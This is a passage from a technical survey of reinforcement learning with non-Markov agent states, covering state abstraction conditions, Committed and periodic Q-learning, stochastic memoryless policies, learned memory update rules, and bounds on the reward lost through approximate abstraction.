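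Hutter gives an even simpler counterexample, in which γ = 0, so only the immediate reward counts. Action α earns 1/6 in ground state 0 and 1 in ground state 1, and it always leads to state 0. Action β earns 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and it leads to either state with equal probability. So α is better in both states. But if we merge the states and judge each action by its average reward when an agent always takes it, α earns 1/6 and β earns 1/4. α looks worse because it always leads to state 0, where both actions earn less.

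This reversal happens only if the weights differ between the two actions. Data from a memoryless behaviour policy would give both actions the same weights, and α would then have the higher value. Jong and Stone's example is therefore more serious for ordinary Q-learning, because it produces the wrong result under any weights.

### Why equal optimal values are enough

If the optimal values agree within each abstract state, the weights no longer matter. Write Q*(z, a) for the value that all ground states in z share, and V*(z) for its maximum over actions. For each ground state s in z, the Bellman equation gives

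Q*(z, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{z′} P(z′ | s, a) V*(z′).

The left side is the same for every s in z, although the reward and the transition probabilities on the right may differ. If we average both sides with any weights w(s), the left side does not change, and the right side becomes the Bellman equation of the averaged model:

Q*(z, a) = r_w(z, a) + γ Σ_{z′} P_w(z′ | z, a) V*(z′).

That equation has only one solution, so the averaged model has the correct optimal values even though its transitions may match the environment poorly. In the opening example, moving weight to the first ground state raises the average reward of abstract state 0 and makes the agent leave that abstract state more slowly, and the two effects cancel.

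Any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action therefore leads to the same values. Singh and colleagues showed that this is impossible for partially observable problems in general.

A similar argument covers a*-irrelevance. For the shared optimal action, the average is still V*(z). For any other action, each ground state's value is at most V*(z), so the average is too. The shared optimal action therefore still attains the maximum, and Hutter proves that the averaged model again gives an optimal policy.

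His theorems assume much less about the environment than this derivation does. The abstraction maps whole histories to a finite set of states, and the environment need not be Markov, stationary or finite. If histories that share an abstract state have the same optimal action values, the optimal policy of the averaged model is optimal in the real environment.

This permits extreme compression. Hutter rounds the optimal value of each action to a grid and merges all histories with the same rounded values. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy within ε of optimal then needs at most

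(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^|𝒜|

abstract states, where |𝒜| is the number of actions. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible return, the bound is 9 million states for two actions. It is the same for every environment, however complex. But it grows exponentially with the number of actions, and for ten actions it is about 6 × 10³⁴.

Hutter also shows that an agent can estimate the averaged model by counting transitions, under weak conditions on the long-run behaviour of the data. He suggests that Q-learning should converge too. *On Q-Learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) proves that it does, even with infinitely many hidden states and in some environments that change over time. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) calls such problems Q-uniform decision processes. One of its examples reduces a process that depends on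 its complete history to three non-Markov states.

Majeed and Hutter describe agreement of the optimal values as necessary and sufficient for convergence. It is necessary for convergence to the true optimal values, because a table with one entry for each abstract state and action cannot hold two different values in one entry. It is not necessary for convergence in general, since the 1994 theorem of Singh and colleagues shows that Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy converges without it.

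The guarantee covers only optimal values. While the agent is still learning, its current policy may have different values in ground states that share an abstract state, and an algorithm that evaluates that policy can get them wrong. For a fixed policy, Hutter therefore needs a separate condition, that the policy's values agree across those ground states.

### The value of the entrance

Even Q*-irrelevance can be stricter than a problem requires. In the basic version of Eberhard and colleagues' corridor, turning away at the entrance gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Walking through gives −1 for each of the k cells and +k at the far end, for a total of 0, so the agent should always go right. The cells look identical, but their optimal values run from 1 in the first cell to k in the last. Merging them therefore satisfies only policy-irrelevance, the level with no guarantee.

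Yet the value of the merged corridor's first cell, 1, does work as the value of the whole corridor. From the entrance, entering then appears to be worth −1 + 1 = 0, which is better than −1. Inside the corridor, the same value also makes going right look best.

Whether Q-learning finds this number depends on where the agent is when it moves right. Let w be the share of its right moves in the corridor that start from the last cell. On that data, the value v of always going right satisfies

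v = (1 − w)(−1 + v) + wk,

so v = k + 1 − 1/w. With ten cells and w = 1/10, the result is 1, as it should be. But an agent that picks a new action at every step wanders back and forth and seldom reaches the end. If only one right move in twenty starts from the last cell, then v = −9, and the agent learns to turn away.

Committed Q-learning, which Eberhard and colleagues propose, changes one line of ordinary Q-learning. The agent chooses an action rule when it enters an abstract state and keeps that rule until the abstract state changes. An agent that chooses to go right then passes through every cell once, so exactly one in k of its right moves starts from the last cell, and v = 1. The commitment doesn't rule out any memoryless policy, because such a policy already uses the same rule throughout an abstract state.

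The rule may be a fixed mixture of actions, which suggests a remedy for the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues. Suppose R = 1, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and each step ends the episode with probability 0.1, in place of discounting. The agent chooses between always taking A, always taking B and tossing a fair coin at each step. Episodes last ten steps on average, and an agent committed to A or B loses 1 on every step after the first. The learned values, averaged per step, are therefore −0.9 for each constant action and 0 for the coin toss, so the agent chooses the coin toss, which is the best memoryless policy. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because it assumes that rewards depend only on what the agent observes.

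### Three ways to measure error in the corridor

In the version of the corridor from the section on failed guarantees, turning away earns 1, so the agent should turn away, but the average value of the cells leads it to enter. That average minimises one of three error measures that Eberhard and colleagues compare, using data from an agent that always goes right. For k = 10 the results are:

| Measure | Corridor value in general | For ten cells | Predicted return for entering | Resulting choice |
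|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value error | (k + 1)/2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Enter (wrong) |
| Bellman error | k | 10 | 9 | Enter (wrong) |
| Bellman risk | 1 | 1 | 0 | Turn away (right) |

The value error is the mean squared difference between the corridor's single value v and each cell's true value, so the best v is the average of the true values. The choice based on this v is wrong for any corridor longer than three cells.

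The Bellman error compares v with the reward plus the next value, separately for each ground state. In every cell but the last, this difference is v − (−1 + v) = 1, whatever v is. Only the last cell's term, (v − k)², depends on v, so v = k minimizes the error. This value leads to the wrong choice for any corridor longer than two cells.

The Bellman risk averages the reward plus the next value over all the cells, then compares that average with v. Setting the difference to zero gives the equation from the previous subsection with w = 1/k, so v = 1. Unlike the Bellman error, the Bellman risk depends only on what the agent observes, so the agent can estimate it from experience.

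TD(0) solves the same averaged equation, so on this data it learns 1, while a Monte Carlo estimate that averages over every visit learns 5.5. This reverses the earlier six-state example, in which Monte Carlo evaluation was right and TD(0) was wrong, so neither method is better for every non-Markov state.

### Quasi-Markov and rewire-robust environments

TD(0) learns the correct values in the corridor because the agent always enters at the same cell. Eberhard and colleagues call an environment quasi-Markov if each abstract state has the same distribution over entry points wherever the agent comes from. The Markov property then holds whenever the abstract state changes, but it may fail in between. It fails inside the corridor, for example, because an agent that counts its steps can predict when it will come out.

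In a quasi-Markov environment, the averaged model provably gives each abstract state the average true value of its entry points. A policy is therefore optimal in the model exactly when it is the best memoryless policy in the environment.

Many environments are not quasi-Markov. Suppose a corridor has two doors, one at the first cell and one near the far end. The value of entering now depends on the door. But if going right is best from both, swapping the doors would not change the optimal policy. To make this idea precise, Eberhard and colleagues define a rewiring, which changes only where the agent lands when it enters an abstract state. A rewiring must keep

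- the probability of moving to each abstract state,
- the transitions within each abstract state, and
- the original entry distributions, which it may mix but not add to.

An environment is rewire-robust if every policy that is optimal in some rewiring is also optimal in the original environment. Quasi-Markov environments qualify because they have no other rewirings. Environments with Q*-irrelevant abstractions also qualify, because changing the entry point within an abstract state doesn't change any optimal value. Rewire-robustness is strictly weaker than Q*-irrelevance, since the corridor is rewire-robust but its abstraction is not Q*-irrelevant.

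The proof that Committed Q-learning finds the best memoryless policy has three steps. First, the learned values converge to the solution of an averaged Bellman equation. Second, that equation describes a particular rewiring, in which the agent always enters each abstract state according to the behaviour policy's average entry distribution. This rewiring is quasi-Markov, so the greedy policy is optimal in it. Third, rewire-robustness implies that this policy is also the best memoryless policy in the real environment.

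Besides the usual conditions on exploration, step sizes and episode termination, the proof requires a finite list of rules for the agent to choose from. It is not known how long that list must be.

Eberhard and colleagues tested the algorithm in corridors of several lengths, with 1,000 random seeds. Both the exploration rate and the step size fell from 0.1 to 0.01 over the first 1,000 steps. Committed Q-learning quickly converged to the optimal policy, while ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors. With so many seeds, chance can't explain the difference. But the corridor was built to expose this weakness, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters in other problems. The agent also explored around its current best policy, which changed as it learned, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy.

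The method can also work with a small amount of memory. In the T-maze, a standard test, the agent sees a signal at the start, walks down a corridor, and must turn up or down at the end according to the signal. No memoryless policy is good enough, but if the agent remembers its first observation and combines it with the current one, the resulting state is rewire-robust. That state doesn't record how far along the corridor the agent is, so it needs less memory than a Markov state.

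### When no single value will do

The environment described earlier shows a limit of this approach. There, the merged states c and d need a shared value above 0 for the agent to choose correctly at a, but below 0 for it to choose correctly at b. Suppose c, which the agent enters from a, has value 1, d, which it enters from b, has value −1, and every earlier move gives zero reward. The behaviour policy moves right, towards the merged state, with probability 1 − δ, and up otherwise. Moving up leads from a to b, and from b to the exit.

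The agent then enters at c with probability 1 − δ and at d with probability δ(1 − δ). Rescaled, the entry weights are 1/(1 + δ) and δ/(1 + δ), so the merged state has a learned value of

(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

This is positive for every δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5 it is 1/3, so from b the agent prefers the merged state to the exit, which is worth 0. That mistake makes b look as good as the merged state, so the two moves from a are tied. If the agent breaks the tie by moving up, it goes on to d and receives −1, when it could have received 1.

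Committed Q-learning still converges here, but the error can't be detected from its values. A method that compares whole policies could still find the right one, or the designer could split the merged state by adding a memory of where the agent came from. Eberhard and colleagues also leave open what happens when an environment is only approximately rewire-robust. They give no measure of closeness and no bound on the loss, though such bounds exist for cases where optimal values approximately agree.

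### Optimal values are unknown at the start

Hutter himself raises a practical objection to building an abstraction from optimal values. If we knew Q*, we could read off the optimal policy and would not need the abstraction. Bisimulation losses avoid this problem because they use observed rewards and transitions.

He replies that the agent can search a set of candidate abstractions without knowing Q* in advance. It compares each candidate with a finer one and keeps a merger of states if the learned values and best actions stay the same. It can't judge a candidate in isolation because the averaged model always satisfies its own Bellman equation, even for the constant abstraction. In Jong and Stone's example, a table that separates high from low gives them values of 3 and 1, so the agent would reject the merger that made Q-learning go wrong.

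Hutter works this out only for unlimited data and a set of candidates that contains an exact abstraction. He also accepts that the agent can't verify the theorem's conditions in practice. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) choose among candidates with a statistical hypothesis test and prove a guarantee for finite samples, under assumptions about the candidates.

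Another reply is to do the computation once and reuse the result. Jong and Stone learn policies in one task, test which variables those policies could ignore, and carry the abstraction over to similar tasks. They run Q-learning 25 times and test statistically whether some action is at least as good as every alternative in all the states they would merge. In their small example, the variable that separates high from low gives p-values of 0.367 and 0.731, so the test correctly identifies it as irrelevant to the optimal policy. The other variable, which separates the first choice from the second, gives p-values of 0.001 or less.

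They also apply the test to a simulated taxi with 500 states. It classifies the passenger's destination as irrelevant while the passenger is waiting, and as relevant almost everywhere once the passenger is in the taxi. Each of the 25 runs took about 75,000 steps to converge, or nearly two million in total, so the method is worthwhile only if later tasks are numerous or take many steps to learn. The test treats a variable as irrelevant by default, so having too little data makes the test more likely to merge states.

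Since policy-irrelevance is unsafe for Q-learning, Jong and Stone use each abstraction only inside an option, an extended action with its own policy. The agent sees the full state when it decides whether to start the option, and ignores the irrelevant variable only while the option runs. If the abstraction is bad, the option yields less reward than the ordinary actions, and the agent learns to avoid it.

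Walsh and colleagues extend the transfer approach to all five levels. They solve several sample tasks, find the variables each abstraction needs, and keep any variable needed in at least one task. With enough sample tasks, the guarantees in the table carry over to new tasks. They call the effort needed to discover Q*- and a*-irrelevant abstractions "admittedly daunting", and they note that the chosen variables may not be enough if there are few sample tasks or the new task is unusual.

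Sometimes the designer can prove that optimal values agree without calculating them. Gualtieri and Platt (2019) do this in *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* for a simulated robot that places pegs on disks in a three-dimensional grid. The robot first sees the whole grid as eight coarse cells, picks one, sees that cell in more detail, and repeats this until it reaches a single position. With three pegs, three disks and 16 positions along each side, this reduces the number of states from about 8 × 10²⁰ to at most 2 × 10¹¹, and the number of actions from 4,096 to 8.

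The robot's view is not Markov, because a long enough history would reveal where every peg and disk is. But Gualtieri and Platt prove that the abstraction is Q*-irrelevant. The robot can see whether its next choice can lead to a reward, and the best future reward after that depends only on the time left and whether it will be holding a peg.

The proof relies on the robot having exactly enough time to pick up and place every peg, so it never runs out of pegs before it runs out of time. If it had more time, its future reward would also depend on how many pegs remained, which it can't see when it is looking closely at one part of the grid.

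## The case for accepting a non-Markov state and changing the learner

A non-Markov state is safe if it satisfies Q*-irrelevance or rewire-robustness, but a designer can rarely check either condition. Stacked frames and recurrent memory are not guaranteed to meet either one, let alone to be Markov. On this view, a non-Markov state is the normal case, and the learning algorithm should be designed for it.

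Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write the general form of an agent state as an update rule,

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where o is the new observation. To update a stack of frames, f drops the oldest frame and adds the newest. In a recurrent network, f is the network itself.

Sinha and Mahajan compare an agent whose state is not Markov to a team whose members act on different information. At step 10 the agent may have lost information it had at step 5, so the best rule for one step depends on the rules it uses at other steps. This is why such an agent can do better by randomising, or by changing its rule over time, as in the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues.

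Sinha and Mahajan prove that if the agent's rule may change at every step, the best deterministic policy does as well as the best randomised one. They imagine a designer who plans all the rules in advance and tracks the joint probabilities of the ground state and the agent state. For given probabilities, the best achievable return is a convex function of the next randomised rule, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of rules, and each corner assigns a single action to each agent state. The designer could use the same calculation to find the best policy, but only with a model of the environment and, as Sinha and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, only for very small problems.

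### Periodic Q-learning

A policy that never stops changing has infinitely many parameters, so no table can hold it. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) therefore consider policies that repeat every L steps. For example, a policy with period 3 rotates through three rules.

Their algorithm keeps L tables of action values, numbered from 0 to L − 1. At time t it updates only table ℓ, where ℓ is the remainder when t is divided by L:

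Q_ℓ(zₜ, aₜ) ← Q_ℓ(zₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + γ maxₐ Q_{ℓ+1}(zₜ₊₁, a) − Q_ℓ(zₜ, aₜ)]

Each table bootstraps from the next one, and table L − 1 bootstraps from table 0. With L = 1, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the tables converge with probability 1 under two conditions. The step sizes must shrink in the usual way. The behaviour policy must also be fixed, with period L, and must lead the environment and the agent state into a repeating cycle of L distributions, in each of which every pair of agent state and action has positive probability. The limit is the only solution of

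Q_ℓ(z, a) = r_ℓ(z, a) + γ Σ_{z′} P_ℓ(z′ | z, a) maxₐ′ Q_{ℓ+1}(z′, a′).

Here r_ℓ and P_ℓ are the averaged rewards and transitions of an effective MDP, with separate weights for each point in the cycle. If the ground states hidden in z tend to occur at different times, these weights distinguish them even though z does not. But if the agent explores the same way at every step, the L distributions are usually identical. The tables then converge to the same values, and the agent learns a stationary policy.

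### An example in which time helps

Sinha and colleagues show how much a periodic policy can gain in an environment with states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In each state, the right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next state, while the wrong action gives a reward of −1 and sends the agent back to state 1. Action 0 is right in states 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, and action 1 is right everywhere else. The agent starts in state 1 and sees only whether its state's number is odd or even.

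An agent that uses its history can work out its state and always act correctly, so at γ = 0.9 it earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. There are only four stationary deterministic policies based on the observation. Two of them take action 1 in odd states, so they never leave state 1 and earn −10. Taking action 0 in odd states and action 1 in even ones earns 1 and −1 in turn, for a return of 0.526. The best choice is to take action 0 always. The agent then passes through states 1, 2 and 3 in a loop with rewards 1, 1 and −1, and its return is

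(1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³) = 4.022.

Randomising makes a negligible difference here. Sinha and colleagues then searched all deterministic policies with periods up to 10:

| Period | Best return | Period | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.022 | 6 | 7.479 |
| 2 | 4.022 | 7 | 9.340 |
| 3 | 7.479 | 8 | 8.488 |
| 4 | 6.184 | 9 | 9.607 |
| 5 | 8.810 | 10 | 8.810 |

A period of 9 recovers more than 90% of the gap between the best stationary policy and full use of history. But the return falls from period 3 to 4, 5 to 6, 7 to 8 and 9 to 10. A longer period can rule out policies that a shorter one allows. For example, a policy that repeats every three steps does not, in general, repeat every four. It does repeat every six, so the best policy of period 6 must be at least as good as the best of period 3. The same holds whenever the new period is a multiple of the old one.

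The odd periods do well in this example because the observation helps the agent count. With period 3, steps 1 and 4 fall at the same point in the cycle, but the agent is in an odd state on step 1 and an even one on step 4. It can therefore tell the first six steps apart. With period 4, steps 1 and 5 look the same although they require different actions, so the agent must make a mistake by step 5.

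The best policy of period 3 acts correctly for five steps and takes the wrong action on the sixth, which sends it back to state 1 just as the cycle of clock and observation restarts. Its return is (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ − γ⁵)/(1 − γ⁶), or about 7.48. If it also acted correctly on step 6, it would fail on step 8, go back to state 1 at the wrong time in its cycle and lose another point there, for a return of about 7.03.

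No periodic policy reaches 10, because the correct sequence of actions never repeats, though policies with long enough periods come arbitrarily close.

### A clock in place of a long memory

A periodic policy is equivalent to a stationary policy whose agent state includes a clock that counts to L. The clock is a small memory, but it can replace a long record of observations, as Sinha and colleagues show with the T-maze. If the corridor has 2n cells, a policy that relies on a window of recent observations and actions needs a window longer than 2n steps to still contain the signal from the start when the agent reaches the junction.

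A policy of period 3 solves the maze for every n using only the current observation. In the corridor, the agent moves on two steps out of every three and waits on the third. It sets off at once if the signal means up, and waits one step first if the signal means down. It then reaches the junction at a different point in the cycle for each signal, so it can use the clock to choose which way to turn. The agent thus stores the signal in the timing of its movements. The walk takes about 50% longer than a direct one, but this doesn't reduce the return because the reward is not discounted. The example proves that a good periodic policy exists, but not that periodic Q-learning would find it.

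### Choosing the behaviour policy and the period

The result of periodic Q-learning still depends on how the agent explores, which is the main weakness of Q-learning on a non-Markov state. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a POMDP with six ground states, two observations and two actions. The best policy of period 2 earns 6.793, and the best stationary deterministic policy earns 2.633. They ran the algorithm with three behaviour policies, and the learned policies earned 6.793, 1.064 and 0.532.

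The best and worst of these results came from behaviour policies that use the same two rules in opposite order. The middle result, 1.064, came from choosing actions by coin toss. That choice doesn't depend on the clock, so the clock doesn't help, and ordinary Q-learning with the same exploration earned the same score. A badly chosen periodic behaviour policy can therefore be worse than one with no period.

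Sinha and colleagues reply that this dependence is unavoidable when the agent state is not Markov, and that adding a period neither creates nor removes it. Ordinary Q-learning was just as sensitive in their experiment, with results of 0, 1.064 and 2.633 for three stationary behaviour policies. This is a fair defence of periodic learning against ordinary Q-learning, but it offers little help in choosing a behaviour policy, and they leave open what makes a good one. Their theorem assumes that the behaviour policy stays fixed, so it does not cover the natural remedy of exploring around the current best policy as it improves.

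The designer must also choose the period L. A larger L requires more tables, and each table is updated only once every L steps, so learning takes more data. It also makes a good behaviour policy harder to find. Sinha and colleagues recommend tuning L. If the agent state is already close to the belief state, L = 1 gives a nearly optimal policy, so a longer period can add little.

One could avoid the drops in the table by trying only the periods 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, each a multiple of the one before. But this sequence grows quickly, and in the example it would miss period 5, which does better than period 6. It also guarantees only that the best available policy does not get worse, so the policy the algorithm learns still could.

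### Learning how much to randomise

An agent without a clock may need to randomise, but Q-learning with the ordinary maximum cannot learn to do so because its greedy policy is deterministic. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan's *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* proposes a method that changes the action probabilities gradually.

The agent first uses Monte Carlo estimates to evaluate its current policy π. The value Q(z, a) is now the expected total by which later rewards exceed the average reward per step, after the agent takes a in z. V(z) is the average of these values over the actions that π takes. The agent then mixes in a small share ε of another policy π′. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that the average reward per step changes by

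ε Σ_z P(z) Σₐ π′(a | z) [Q(z, a) − V(z)],

plus an error of order ε², where P(z) is how often the agent sees z under π. If some action has a value above V(z), a small enough shift towards it therefore raises the average reward. A change of policy also changes the weights of the hidden ground states, which is what misleads a greedy learner. But with a small shift the weights barely move, and the resulting error is only of order ε².

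In the two-state problem, when the agent takes A with probability p, its Monte Carlo values satisfy Q(A) − Q(B) = 4(1 − 2p)R. This is the slope of the average reward, −(1 − 2p)²R, with respect to p. With p = 0.9 and R = 1, the agent earns −0.64 per step and B has the higher value. Switching to B completely would lower the reward to −1, but moving a tenth of the way, to p = 0.81, would raise it to −0.38. Further small steps bring the agent to the best memoryless policy, p = 0.5, where the slope is zero.

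Williams and Singh's *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* tested a modified version that updates the policy after every step. On the two-state problem, it approached the even mixture. They also tested it on an extended game of scissors, paper, stone against an opponent who exploits any habit. An agent that always plays the same move eventually loses every round, but the learning agent came within about one percentage point of the ideal mixture of its five moves.

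In a grid world with 11 states and six observations, the learned stochastic policy earned an average reward of 0.047 per step, against 0.024 for the best deterministic memoryless policy. An earlier method with memory had earned 0.12, so randomising recovered only part of the reward lost to the missing information.

Their last test, which is closer to an application, has jobs of three types arriving at three servers, each fastest at one type. The agent sees the type of the next job but not the lengths of the queues. The best deterministic policy always uses the matching server and places 87% of the jobs. The learned policy placed 95%, mainly because it sent about a quarter of the most common type to the server with the least work, which makes a full queue less likely. Williams and Singh show single runs, which they describe as representative.

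Jaakkola and colleagues prove only that the full version of their method reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. They note that it is easy to construct problems in which a better policy exists.

### Returns that bootstrap less

Another remedy is to bootstrap less, as Sarsa(λ) does when λ is high. At λ = 1 it uses complete returns.

Peshkin and colleagues tried this on a task in which an agent drives a cart to a loading point and back but cannot observe whether the cart is loaded. The agent had one bit of memory that it could set or clear. With five locations, λ = 1 worked best, and most runs found the shortest route.

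A variant of the task shows where complete returns fail. It has a second loading point, and the agent receives a penalty at the end of the trip if it loads there. Sarsa(1) penalises every action on that trip equally, including the many that were correct, and it did not reliably find a good policy. An alternative called VAPS, run as a pure policy search, did so consistently. It changes each table entry in proportion to

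N(z, a) − E[N(z, a)],

where N(z, a) is the number of times the agent took a in z and E[N(z, a)] is the number its policy would lead us to expect. A single unusual choice therefore receives more of the blame than routine ones.

So complete returns correct the error from bootstrapping, but the agent still has to work out which action was responsible. They also do not correct errors caused by the policy's effect on the weights, as Young and Sutton's examples showed. The evidence from Peshkin and colleagues is old and comes from very small problems.

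### When old observations stop mattering

A more direct repair is to give the agent more memory. The cart needs only one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. It drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. But the agent has to learn when to set and clear the bit. Until it does, the bit carries no information about the load, and the agent must learn from a state that is still far from Markov.

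A window of the last n observations and actions requires no such learning. It works well if older observations add little information, a condition that the theory of filter stability makes precise. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs about the ground state, then see the same observations and actions. The filter, the rule that updates the belief, is stable if their beliefs converge over time. What happened before the window then hardly affects the present belief.

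For example, suppose a hidden switch flips with probability 0.1 at every step and the agent never sees it. One observer is sure the switch starts on, and another is sure it starts off. Their probabilities for "on" differ by 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten. As the random flips accumulate, the starting position matters less, so the agent gains little by remembering it.

In the four-state example with abstract states A, B and C, by contrast, two observers who disagree at the start disagree just as much after a thousand steps if the agent keeps taking a₁ in B. The signal in the T-maze never fades either.

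According to Velicheti and colleagues, Ali Devran Kara and Serdar Yüksel used filter stability to prove that Q-learning on a finite window can find a nearly optimal policy. The bound on the lost value is the expected error in the agent's belief, accumulated over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about ten steps at γ = 0.9.

The obvious objection to a long window is the size of its table. With two observations and two actions, a window of ten observations and the nine actions between them has 2¹⁹ possible values, or about 524,000, whereas the current observation combined with a clock of period 10 has only 20. And unless the filter is stable, the window may not be even approximately Markov. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the memory on practical grounds and then adding a period, since their analysis applies to any agent state. A recurrent network avoids the large table, but it doesn't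 guarantee an approximately Markov state either.

### Learning the agent state itself

The methods so far take the update rule f as given, except for the memory bit that the agent sets itself. Two papers from 2026 include the choice of f in the learning problem and judge each rule by the reward it leads to.

Velicheti and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop takes a candidate update rule and runs Q-learning with the smoothed maximum on data the agent has already collected. The outer loop runs the resulting policy in the real environment, measures its return and picks the next candidate. For POMDPs, they prove that an outer loop that compares nearby rules converges to a point where the return has no upward slope. If the candidates are mixtures of a few suitable base rules, an outer loop that uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the returns so far, converges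 to the best rule in the family.

In their test, the agent sees one of three targets, then receives blank observations until it has to choose the matching action. With two memory states and three base rules, Bayesian optimisation reached a total reward of 0.474, the same as an exhaustive search, while the local method stopped at 0.191. But when they replaced the three base rules with copies of one rule, the best reward was still 0.462, so the choice of mixture added little. With random rules, the best reward was −0.453, so the method needs a designer who can supply sensible base rules. Adding memory states helped only up to three, one for each target.

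Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, learn the update rule and the policy together. They treat the update as a second random choice: the agent draws its next memory state from a distribution ν and then draws its action from a policy π. Both have adjustable parameters θ. For an episode of H steps, the gradient of the expected total reward is the average over episodes of

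Σₜ (rₜ + … + r_H) × ∇ [log ν(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) + log π(aₜ | zₜ)].

Memory updates and actions that precede high rewards therefore become more likely. The formula needs no Markov assumption. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's probabilities and the environment's, and its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms may depend on the whole history, but they don't depend on θ, so they disappear from the gradient.

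This also answers the objection about the behaviour policy, since the agent learns from the policy it is currently running. However, old data no longer fit once the policy has changed, and the result can depend on where learning starts. Kar and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks to zero, so the method may settle at a policy that is only locally best, or at another point where the gradient is zero.

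They compare their method with two methods that train the agent state to predict rewards and observations. The five tasks are two mazes, a medical treatment task, a machine repair task and a pole-balancing task in which the agent sees only velocities. Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds. Their method had the highest median score on all five tasks when they compared the best checkpoint from each run. This suggests that an agent with a small memory can do better when it uses reward to learn what to remember than when it learns to predict rewards and observations. But the tasks are small, and the other two methods used standard settings from earlier work.

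The learning curves also fluctuated, especially in the mazes, because complete returns vary widely between episodes. The usual fix is to replace the returns with learned values, but here those values depend on the agent's entire history, and Kar and colleagues know of no efficient way to estimate them.

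## Whether a small loss of information costs only a little reward

Many agent states are almost Markov, meaning that they predict the future slightly worse than the full history would. Training an encoder to approximate a Markov state makes sense only if these slightly worse predictions lose little reward. Several theorems bound how much reward an agent can lose by using such a state. But counterexamples show that merging just two ground states can make an agent perform very badly. In the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

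### Bounds on the loss

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) relaxes Q*-irrelevance by allowing an abstraction to merge two ground states if their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. A planner then builds an averaged model with any fixed weights, solves it exactly and uses the resulting policy in the real environment.

Averaging introduces an error of at most ε at each step, and these errors add up, with discounting, to at most ε/(1 − γ) in the model's action values. We saw earlier that acting greedily on inexact values multiplies their error by at most 2/(1 − γ). The policy therefore loses at most

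2ε/(1 − γ)².

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, out of a highest possible return of 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which is useless because no return can exceed 100.

Abel and colleagues also bound the loss for an approximate form of model-irrelevance. Here, merged states may differ by at most ε in their rewards and in their probabilities of reaching each abstract state. The loss is then at most

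[2ε + 2γ(N − 1)ε]/(1 − γ)³.

In the 2016 paper, N is the number of ground states. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abel restates the bound using the number of abstract states instead and credits Taïga and colleagues with reducing the exponent from 3 to 2.

The approximate-information-state bound of Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues is tighter and more general. It applies to any agent state z that the agent computes from its history h, together with any model of z that predicts a reward r̂ and next-state probabilities P̂. The model must satisfy two conditions for every history and action:

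|E[r | h, a] − r̂(z, a)| ≤ ε

Σ_{z′} |Pr(z′ | h, a) − P̂(z′ | z, a)| ≤ δ.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the model's optimal policy then loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The agent state itself need not be Markov, but ε and δ are worst-case errors, not averages.

This comparison of the bounds uses γ = 0.9, ten abstract states and a tolerance of 0.01 for rewards and for each transition probability. The errors in the ten probabilities can add up to 0.1, so δ = 0.1.

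| Bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Model similarity, exponent 3 | 182 |
| Model similarity, exponent 2 | 18.2 |
| Approximate information state | 9.2 |

Only the last is below the highest possible return of 10, and only slightly. If the model instead puts one percentage point of probability on the wrong outcome, δ = 0.02 and the bound falls to 2.

Researchers are still tightening and applying such bounds. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls an earlier error bound for merging states "fairly loose". It also removes an explicit factor of 2/(1 − γ) from a bound on how much merging can change the optimal values. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) applies an older bound by Ravindran and Barto to agents whose feedback arrives late.

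### Why small errors cost more over long horizons

A better proof could not remove all dependence on the horizon. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step until an accident ends the episode. At each step, a coin toss puts it in one of two ground states that the abstraction merges. In one state, action A is safe and action B has a 1% chance of causing an accident. In the other, the risks are reversed.

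An agent that sees the ground state never has an accident. An agent that sees only the merged state has a 0.5% chance of an accident at every step, whatever it does. It therefore loses 0.43 of a possible return of 10 at γ = 0.9, 33 of 100 at γ = 0.99, and 833 of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The averaged model has δ = 0.01, so the approximate-information-state bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.9, about twice the true loss.

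Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a general version for episodes of H steps. Let η_R be the largest difference in reward between merged states, and let η_P be the largest total difference in their probabilities of reaching the abstract states. Treating merged states as one then costs at most about

Hη_R + ½H²η_P

per episode, and some environments reach this limit up to a constant factor. Doubling the length of the episode can therefore quadruple the cost of an error in the transitions.

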